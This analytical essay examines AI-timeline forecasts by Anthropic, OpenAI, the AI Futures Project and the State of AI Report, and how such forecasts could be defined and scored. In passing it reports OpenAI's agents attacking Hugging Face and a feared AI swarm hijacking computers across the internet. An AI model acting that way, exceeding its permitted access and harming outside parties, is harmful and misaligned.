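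The events of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that, at least for now. In September, Claude was leading about a quarter of the research at Anthropic, and two months later it helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Greenblatt's imagined schedule also had AI reaching full strength in AI research first, and somewhat later in other fields.

His approach avoids some of the counting. He asks what work the AI could take over instead of listing its properties, and an AI would need most of the six properties to take over a laboratory's remote work. But evidence about this arrives slowly and often concerns something else. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), for example, draws on 207,000 research sessions to show how researchers use the model and why they use it more for some tasks than for others. Because it studies scientists using Claude, it helps show what they delegate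 today but can't show whether Claude could do the work without them.

### What Anthropic was saying in late 2026

By autumn, Amodei had shifted his focus from when powerful AI would arrive to how fast everyone was approaching it. He wrote in his September essay that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that companies had to slow down. The closest thing to a dated forecast in his opening argument is a worry that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He gives no probability for this, and the window runs from March to September 2027, which includes Greenblatt's test date.

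On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". He proposed legislation that would include speed limits, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Neither essay opens by repeating or withdrawing the early-2027 date. He may think powerful AI is now so close that the exact month doesn't matter, or the date may have become awkward. In September he hoped that a slowdown might give an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability", so he evidently thought those levels were still ahead.

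The call to slow down makes the original forecast harder to score, because Anthropic didn't say in March 2025 whether its date allowed for safety delays. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, the company could say that it, and perhaps the whole industry, held back on purpose. That might be true, but a scorer would find it very hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or Anthropic had helped keep it from coming true.

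As of early December 2026, a few weeks of "late 2026" remain, and Greenblatt's test date is almost seven months away. Anthropic could still state a probability, name the properties that must hold, and say whether it is assuming a slowdown. But a probability published now would be a forecast about the next seven months and couldn't replace the one the company left out in March 2025.

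## OpenAI's two dated research goals

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they were aiming for an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI, 2025). They gave no date for AGI.

When a viewer asked when AGI would happen, Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that AGI would be a process lasting some years, which had already begun. He thought it "much more useful" to set a date for an automated AI researcher, "and define what that means", than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. Pachocki said OpenAI had once thought of AGI as a single point in time. But computers beat people at chess, then at Go, then learned to converse and to solve mathematics problems, and he now treats such milestones as rough signs of how many years remain.

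This is a good reason to change the question. A manager can give a researcher a project and check the result, which is hard to do with "most intellectual work". AI that does AI research would also matter to people who disagree about what AGI is, since it could speed up later progress.

But the livestream didn't include the definition Altman had in mind. Pachocki said the interns would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers by using a lot of computing power, and that the 2028 system would carry out larger research projects autonomously. An intern might be a second-year undergraduate or someone about to finish a doctorate. The press also went back to using "AGI", the word Altman had tried to avoid. TechRadar promised "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in the headline of *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

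### Goals and forecasts

Altman called both dates "plausible". He added that OpenAI might be totally wrong and had missed goals "miserably" before. Later in the broadcast, however, he saw a "realistic shot" at a very important step forward by September 2026. The next day he posted a summary on X, which Kellogg (2025) copied in *Bluesky Thread*. In the post, he called the dates "internal goals", said that OpenAI might "totally fail", and gave the public interest as the reason for announcing them.

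OpenAI's statements about these goals don't include a probability. If "plausible" meant 30%, a forecaster would get a Brier score of 0.49 if the intern arrived on time. If it meant 70%, the score would be 0.09. Reporters mostly implied a probability above 70%. The TechCrunch headline *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* (Bellan, 2025) replaced "plausible" with "will have". The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction" of what OpenAI expected.

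A goal differs from a forecast because the speaker works to bring it about. OpenAI can move staff and chips towards an automated researcher, so meeting the date would be evidence of effort as well as foresight. A company may also sensibly set a goal it expects to miss, because people achieve more with an ambitious target than with a safe one. In that case, missing the goal would not show that the company's beliefs were wrong.

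The speaker also has some control over what the goal means. A team that has announced a date but defined the goal loosely can most easily meet the date by settling for a lesser result. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers who have worked towards "an intern" for a year will naturally come to think of an intern as roughly what they have built.

Altman called the two dates the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research programme, and Pachocki said the company used them to plan and organize its work. A company that plans around a date is worse off if the date is unrealistic, so these goals are worth taking more seriously than an idle forecast. But readers can't infer from the planning how likely OpenAI thought it was to meet them.

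### The announcement of September 2026

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by its own measurements, the company had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. The evidence came mainly from how OpenAI's staff use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps.

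The most widely repeated figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as of mid-August. Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day a person worked. Several agents can run at once, and the total includes the helpers that agents start. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked.

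This measures how much work OpenAI's researchers delegate to agents, not how much research the agents produce, because an agent that spends all night pursuing a bad idea adds as many hours as one that finds a serious bug. Kahn's (2026) *Fortune* article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, nonetheless began by saying that the agents produced more than three days of research output per human day. Actual output could be lower than that, or higher if an agent does in an hour what takes a person a day.

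The spending figures have the same weakness. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The gap between the two figures suggests that a minority of heavy users account for much of the activity, so the 3.1 average may describe few people's working day.

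Willison (2026), a blogger who writes about AI, noticed that median spending on OpenAI's chart stayed at around $150 a day into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, some of the increase may be because the new model costs more per task. Or the model may have been so much better that staff gave it far more work, which would be evidence for the claim. The spending figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

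The success rates come closest to testing the goal. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and OpenAI wrote that agents still needed significant steering, especially on complex work.

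If agents had succeeded at, for illustration, 80% of the tasks in that group, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. That is consistent with a definition that includes "under human direction", and the count treats a one-line clarification the same as a rescue. The difference in task length is more awkward, because four to eight hours is at most one working day, while the goal concerns tasks that take a few days. If people have to help more as tasks get harder, as OpenAI reported, the share completed without help is presumably lower for three-day tasks.

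The selection of tasks also makes the success rate hard to interpret. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which are common in research. Researchers also chose what to delegate. They may have learned to pick tasks that agents do well, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the agents, or they may have become more ambitious, which would hide some of the improvement. The second effect was probably present, because OpenAI found that staff delegated longer and higher-level work as the year went on.

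Pachocki (2026) gave a further reason for caution the same day, writing in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Well-defined tasks with known outcomes are among the easiest parts of research to measure, so AI systems could become good at them well before they become good at choosing promising questions or noticing that an experiment has answered the wrong question.

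The remaining evidence is mixed. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. Researchers were asking fewer questions in a main internal help channel, and one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. This evidence is informal but fairly persuasive, because staff had no obvious reason to stop asking colleagues for help unless they were getting it elsewhere. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the text that agents produced, but this may understate their role in planning, since a good plan can be a paragraph long while the code to carry it out can take thousands of lines.

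OpenAI said that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these measures, because the tasks that AI does badly will take up more and more of people's time. It didn't claim that research was going three times as fast. It also said that many of its staff believed agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, which was Pachocki's original description of what an intern would do, but it offered this as a broad impression, without a number.

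### Who defined the intern, and when

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) complained the next day that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the assessment, and that nobody outside could check the work. The article accepted that the figures were probably accurate. It objected that the people being judged had chosen what to count, and that the definition was modest because it included the terms "well-defined", "human direction" and "a few days".

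The charge about the definition is partly unfair, because OpenAI had stated the main part of it before September. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026), published on 20 March, Pachocki described the intern as a system you can delegate tasks to "that would take a person a few days". That was nearly five months after the livestream, but almost six months before the announcement, so critics had time to object to the standard.

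The September definition changed the wording slightly, replacing "a person" with "a skilled researcher", which makes the test harder. It also added "well-defined" and "under human direction", which make the test easier, though "delegate" already implied that someone was in charge. Neither definition included the speed-up that Pachocki described in October 2025 or the "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" (the chips that run AI models) that Altman mentioned on X.

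The March definition also went well beyond the limit Pachocki gave for AI in October, which was tasks of about five hours. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days, the limit had to rise almost fivefold in 11 months, doubling about every five months. Ryan Greenblatt extended METR's trend to assess Anthropic's forecast and got about 16 hours by the end of 2026 at a 50% success rate. The comparison is rough, because Pachocki's five hours came from programming contests and METR's trend from software tasks. Still, OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked a definition it was certain to meet by September.

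The definition didn't specify how often the system must succeed. In the same March interview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, Pachocki said experiments that used to take him a week of coding now took AI a weekend. On a loose reading of the definition, the intern therefore already existed when he defined it. He evidently didn't think so, and said he wouldn't let AI "take the reins and design the whole thing". The phrase "a few days" didn't capture whatever he thought was still missing.

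An independent judge would not have solved the problem. Given only the September definition, a judge would have had to decide whether "can carry out" means one success in ten or nine in ten, who picks the tasks, and how much direction an intern may receive. Two honest judges could have reached opposite verdicts from the same data. A missing pass mark is a worse problem than self-grading, because without one outsiders have no definite standard to check against, even if OpenAI gives them everything.

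The claim is easy to believe if it allows for plenty of human help and doesn't imply a particular success rate. OpenAI also deserves credit for returning to the goal in the month it had named, and for publishing facts that critics could use against it. For example, the figure for human interventions that Gear Live emphasized came from OpenAI's own post.

Gear Live suggested ignoring the internal figures and watching whether better models arrive faster than before, which outsiders can at least see. But the pace of releases also depends on how much computing power OpenAI buys and how long it spends on safety testing. A change in pace therefore wouldn't show whether OpenAI had an AI intern or whether the intern caused the change.

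### What the March 2028 goal would need

OpenAI has already softened the second goal. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher". In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems alongside its own staff. The September announcement again referred to "an automated AI researcher", but said it would work under human supervision.

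A judge could already call the June version true. Agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human one in August 2026, so they accounted for about 76% (3.1 ÷ 4.1) of the hours spent on OpenAI's research that month. Few people would accept that as the arrival of an AI researcher, and OpenAI hasn't suggested it. The change in wording may also reflect a change of aim, since the June essay said that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. A record of each version and the reason for each change would show whether OpenAI had lowered its expectations or changed its aim.

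OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, tracks "AI Self-improvement" as one of three areas and sets a "Critical" threshold for it. One form of that threshold, as quoted in the May 2026 critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, is AI that causes a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The critique objects that the policy doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months." It proposes that OpenAI halt when AI can complete tasks longer than two months half the time, by METR's measure, with an independent body deciding.

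That test sets a number and specifies who judges the result, and the March 2028 goal could do the same. METR's measure isn't ideal for this goal because it covers software tasks, while a researcher also has to decide what is worth trying. The table gives a version closer to what Pachocki described in October 2025. Its numbers are examples, and OpenAI could reasonably choose others.

| Part | What OpenAI has said | A version that a judge could apply |
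|---|---|---|
| Task set | "larger research projects" | 100 projects from OpenAI's plans, each needing one to three months of a skilled researcher's time |
| Success rate | no figure | reviewers accept the results of at least 50 |
| Human help | "under human supervision" | one written brief, then at most two hours of a person's time per project |
| Deadline | "by March of 2028" | the system exists, released or not, by the end of 31 March 2028 |
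| Probabilities | "plausible"; "strong progress" | the chance of passing by the end of March in 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2031 |
| Judge | OpenAI | an outside body that draws the projects and publishes the result |

The judge should draw the projects at random, so that OpenAI can't offer only the kind that agents do well. OpenAI can't list the projects in advance, because nobody knows what its researchers will be working on in 2028, but it can publish the selection method now. Some projects should begin with a broad question and leave the AI to choose the experiments, because otherwise the test would only measure whether the AI can do an intern's work for longer.

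A test of 100 projects would leave less to luck than a small one. If the pass mark were half the projects, an AI that really succeeds 45% of the time would pass a 20-project test about 41% of the time and a 100-project test about 18% of the time. The judge would also need a rule for good projects with disappointing results, since many sound ideas turn out not to work. Reviewers could read reports by AI and by people without knowing which was which, and count a well-supported negative result as a success.

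The limit on human help matters as much as the success rate, because without it a human researcher could do the hardest parts of every project and the AI would still get the credit. Two hours is strict for a project of several months. A looser limit would also be defensible if OpenAI set it beforehand and the judge could see a log of what people did. OpenAI should also say how much computing power the system may use, because an AI researcher that needs a whole data centre for each project would change the world less than one that can run as thousands of copies at once.

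It is awkward for a company to give a probability of success when it may decide to slow down. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and Pachocki has said he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. OpenAI could give separate probabilities for success at full speed, success with a serious slowdown, and the slowdown itself. If it put these at 60%, 20% and 30% respectively, its overall probability of success would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

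It would also have to define a serious slowdown, because restricting one model need not slow the whole programme. When OpenAI tightened security around Astra in August, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in one group of training workloads fell by 59.2% the following week. Greater use by other models offset about 85% of that reduction. If OpenAI has not built an AI researcher by the end of March 2028, it could blame restrictions like these, and a judge would need to know how much work had moved elsewhere.

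The judge would need access to unreleased models, internal research plans and records of what staff did, which OpenAI has commercial and security reasons to guard. The company wants the law to require AI developers to report their progress towards automated research, and Pachocki has suggested that third-party auditors could enforce safety limits on further development. Those auditors would need to see much of the same material, so they could also run this test with little extra risk to OpenAI's secrets.

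## The AI Futures Project's published probabilities

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, publishes several probabilities for each milestone it forecasts, whereas neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has put a percentage on its dates. The project's forecasters each give their own probabilities, date each version, and chart new versions against old ones.

The group also campaigns for AI development to slow down. In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out ways for the American government to hold back the most capable systems. On 1 December, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. Early dates make the case for slowing down more urgent, so the group has a motive to favor them, but it has published enough for a hostile reader to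 check whether it does.

### Three milestones

The group's first milestone, Automated Coder (AC), is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) applies a similar test to research, and is met when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and is the closest of the three to AGI.

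The definitions of AC and SAR are much more precise than "powerful AI", but they depend on a choice that no company is likely to face. A company that had reached AC would probably keep many of its engineers, because people and AI together may still do better than AI alone. An outsider might therefore see no change when the company reaches AC. A judge would have to ask the managers whether they would give up the engineers or the AI, or infer the answer from how much AI speeds up the engineers. Kokotajlo roughly equates AC with AI making coding about 20 times as fast.

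### The August forecasts

On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave these dates for AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, but their medians differ by more than two years and their 90% dates by 40 years. A single averaged forecast for the group would have hidden this disagreement. If AC has not arrived by April 2030, Kokotajlo's squared error for that date will be 0.81, while Lifland's will be a little over 0.25. When a reader remarked that their medians for TED-AI were not converging either, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

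The numbers come partly from a model and partly from judgment. The group's favorite method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In its simplest version, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The quantity that doubles therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

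months to AC = 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21

This puts AC in May 2028. The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff estimate theirs at about 4, which would move AC up to about September 2027. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and starting there would put AC in spring 2030.

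Kokotajlo's overall median is earlier than May 2028, partly because progress in the full model speeds up as AI begins to help with research. That model can also start from METR's task lengths or from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three starting points gave him nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident. However, he chose the inputs for all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The authors acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland admitted seeing results from the simple model before choosing his uplift figures.

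Each forecaster then adjusts the result. Halstead's version of the model gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought these figures were too confident and cut them to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes nobody has noticed yet. Because they explain these adjustments, readers can later tell whether the model or the forecaster was wrong.

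### How the dates moved before November

The medians for AC had been getting earlier all year. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, mainly because AI had progressed faster on long coding tasks than they expected. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought AC would require AI to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year, though the definition of AC had not changed.

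By August, both medians were about two years earlier than in January. The comparison is slightly inexact because only in August did Lifland and colleagues make clear that their forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their supporting documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had assumed no such delays. They edited the documents to match the clarified assumption and announced the edit, but a proper forecast log would have kept the old wording beside the old numbers.

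### The surprise in November

On 5 November METR published the results of eleven weeks of research at Anthropic, during which its team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public measure was an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many tests. According to the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was very uncertain.

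Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

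Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's findings into a number they could compare with their own forecasts. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, then AI alone adds 0.72, making progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes a much larger speedup in researchers' work. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If that computing power grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers'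 work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or roughly four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's estimate for the present is about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Because the group had published its numbers, anyone can see that the model was wrong and by how much. A forecaster with only a general feeling that things were moving quickly could have said afterwards that they expected roughly this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found the result unsurprising and was surprised that so many others hadn't. He may well have been right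 all along, but a scorer would need a probability he wrote down before November to compare his forecast with the model's.

The 4% needs some care, because even a perfect model would produce a surprise this large about once in every 25 forecasts. But this forecast was important to the group, since the speed-up of research drives everything later in its model. A bigger problem is that the 1.7 is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one, in which case AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that extra computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. If AI were responsible for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the factor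 would be 1.45.

To update their forecast, the authors kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, which fits a slower rise. I would not rely too heavily on these dates, because the filter kept only unusual runs and the authors could not firmly establish why the model had missed. Their simpler methods, mostly extrapolations of recent trends, put SAR between July 2027 and mid-2028.

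All the authors concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The TED-AI forecast goes further beyond the evidence. Tadepalli notes that METR studied how fast AI is taking over AI research, while people who expect AGI late usually doubt the next step, from superhuman AI research to expertise in everything else. That step may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. In the LessWrong post *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) tests a related doubt with a model derived from the group's own. In that model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if AI gets better at judging whether a measured gain has real value as quickly as it gets better at other research judgment, and in February 2029 if it improves at that skill a sixth as fast.

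### Comparing the same milestone

In November, Kokotajlo's median for SAR moved earlier by about a year or more, a change that readers could easily have missed if they looked only at the main dates. In August, he had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and three months later the news was that it would probably arrive in 2027. His August median for AC, an easier milestone, was also in 2027 (November).

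Lifland's change was larger. An AI that can replace a company's researchers can presumably replace its programmers too, so anyone who thinks SAR will probably arrive in 2027 should also think AC will probably arrive by then. Lifland's August median for AC was January 2030, so it must have moved at least two years in three months. The previous two-year shift took seven months.

A third comparison is for TED-AI. In the forecast Ord quoted earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo gave it a 27% chance of arriving by 2028. The low end of the group's November range is 35%, for a deadline a year earlier.

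### Grading *AI 2027*

The group has also graded its scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo scored each numerical prediction by how fast the world was moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning as fast and 0.5 meaning half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

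The overall figure depended on how the authors combined these results. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They used the category figures, which they thought were the better guide. This choice made their scenario look less accurate and its dates less urgent, which is evidence against the suspicion that they grade to suit their campaign.

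Another difficulty was that one of the group's original graphs, which projected the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, showed a curve that did not match the group's model. Real progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by the published curve and 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures. The second is more useful for judging the model, but a scorer working from a forecast log would have to use the first, because that was the forecast readers saw. Otherwise any forecaster could explain away a miss by finding an error in the old chart.

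In July the authors added a note saying that newer data suggested a pace of about 75%, and in August they put it at roughly 70–90%. Some of the rise may come from changes in the grading. That month they dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which presumably removed the poor SWE-bench result. They also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. Ignoring old results is reasonable when estimating current speed, but comparing February with August requires grading both lists of predictions in the same way.

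The authors left in the worst result, on public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen as the measure showed no progress, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. When a reader said he trusted the survey more than their impression, one of the authors agreed that people with no other information should. This is a small example of resolution criteria working as intended, since the authors had picked the measure before they knew it would count against them.

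A single percentage can also hide the most important measure, the speed-up of AI research. In February the group estimated that this speed-up was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. In November the authors calculated that, if METR was right, it was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this change may reflect better evidence rather than faster progress, because METR had access to internal data that the group lacked in February.

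### One year in the headline

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and numerical as they could. The title still gave only a year. The host of AXRP told Lifland that visitors to the site saw the story first and had to click through to find the numerical forecasts. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a note near the top explaining that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were later.

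A year after that note, the group put 2027 in a headline again when it subtitled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The subtitle gives no probability, leaves out the assumption about a slowdown, and refers to an intelligence explosion, which is not one of the three milestones. The new forecast is also stronger than the old one, not a return to it as "After All" suggests. The old 2027 was only a modal year, but in November 2026 all the authors thought SAR more likely than not to arrive in 2027.

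凤凰网 reported the update more carefully than the group did in its own headline. Its headline says, roughly, that a super AI researcher may arrive next year, and the article includes the condition about a slowdown. Even Tadepalli, who had studied the evidence closely, gives the 35–65% range for TED-AI and then restates it as a prediction, although the range is centered on even odds, writing, "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". The group could have avoided some of this by writing "Superhuman AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies slow down", which is hardly any longer.

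### If somebody slows down

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). On a strict reading, this deliberate delay already breaks the August forecasts' assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecasts allow for small delays and exclude only a "substantial deliberate slowdown".

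Anthropic's measures look too small to count as substantial, and Lifland wrote that Amodei's essay announcing them did not go far enough. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the waiting period through the group's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind.

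Even so, 37 days could matter if SAR arrived just after the deadline. If it arrived in late January 2028, the group could say that it would have come in 2027 without the wait. A scorer could extend the deadline by the estimated delay, but the estimate would come from the group's own model, which gave a probability of less than 4% to what apparently happened in November. Someone else would have to make the estimate, preferably before the deadline.

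A larger slowdown could make the forecast impossible to score. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. If governments adopted the cap, as the group wants, and SAR had not arrived by the end of 2027, readers could not tell whether the forecast was wrong or the cap had delayed SAR.

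The group's supporters could also count only the successes. If SAR arrives in 2027 despite a slowdown, they will call the forecast correct, and if it doesn't, they can call the forecast void. Over many forecasts, this would make any conditional forecaster look more accurate than they are. The judge should therefore decide whether the condition held without considering whether the milestone arrived, and should cancel the forecast if the condition didn't hold, even if the milestone arrived.

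The group still has a good reason for using the condition. Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what would happen otherwise, and a forecast that includes the chance of a slowdown mixes that question with whether a slowdown will happen. The forecasters could publish forecasts with and without the condition, along with a threshold for "substantial". Larsen and Dean's plan would supply some of the evidence for applying the threshold, because companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and an independent auditor would check the figures. A judge could then see whether the share going to more capable AI had fallen below a level the forecasters had set in advance.

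## How the choice of milestone moves the date

Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, has published the State of AI Report every year since 2018, and each edition ends with forecasts for the next 12 months. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from the October 2026 edition, lists nine. Eight of them describe something a judge could look for, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable for purchases made by AI agents, but the ninth is, in full, "AGI 2027."

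Benaich gave no definition and no probability. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), Lee (2026) found that the only reason given for the forecast on the report's website was that AI is progressing very fast.

### A forecast that could fail

Benaich's team is unusually careful about checking its forecasts. Under the grading rules of the State of AI Report (2026), every forecast should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline". A year later the team marks each forecast as a hit, a partial or a miss and gives a reason, and it never edits the original wording. By October 2026 it had marked 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The latest ten had two hits, five partials and three misses, the worst result since the first year.

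The record doesn't include probabilities, so it's hard to judge how good the forecasts were. Of the 69 forecasts, 33 came true, which means the team was far too cautious if it gave each one a 20% chance, but far too confident if it gave each one an 80% chance.

Still, the record shows that a numerical threshold can keep a forecaster from claiming a hit on loosely related evidence. In 2025 the team forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from "agentic checkout", in which an AI agent completes the purchase, and that spending on AI agent advertising would reach $5 billion. Before grading the forecast, the team explained what would count in the State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*. The software company Salesforce had attributed $262 billion of online holiday sales, about 20% of the world total, to the influence of AI and agents, but that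 figure includes purchases people made themselves after getting advice from an AI. Benaich could have cited the 20% as a hit if the forecast had been "AI agents will change how people shop", but he had to mark it as a miss because it specified a percentage of sales completed by agents.

The advertising half worked less well. As the team acknowledged, no public tracker of such spending existed, so nobody was measuring whether it had reached the forecast's threshold.

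"AGI 2027" has no such threshold, so Lee expects people to argue in a year's time over whether it came true, with no way to settle it. The argument had begun before the forecast came out. On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI sceptic, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticizes both men, and objects that Marcus helped write a definition of AGI but then argued from ten requirements in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence. Benaich's forecast was already out of date when he published it if AGI came in 2026, as it did by Huang's standard, but it could easily be wrong by years under the requirements in Marcus's bet.

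Scoring "AGI 2027" as a partial wouldn't be fair, because the team gives a partial when a forecast is right in direction but fails a specific condition, and this forecast has no specific condition. A partial counts as half a hit in one of the team's two accuracy figures. A 2018 forecast sets an awkward precedent. The team predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives, and later scored this as a partial with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

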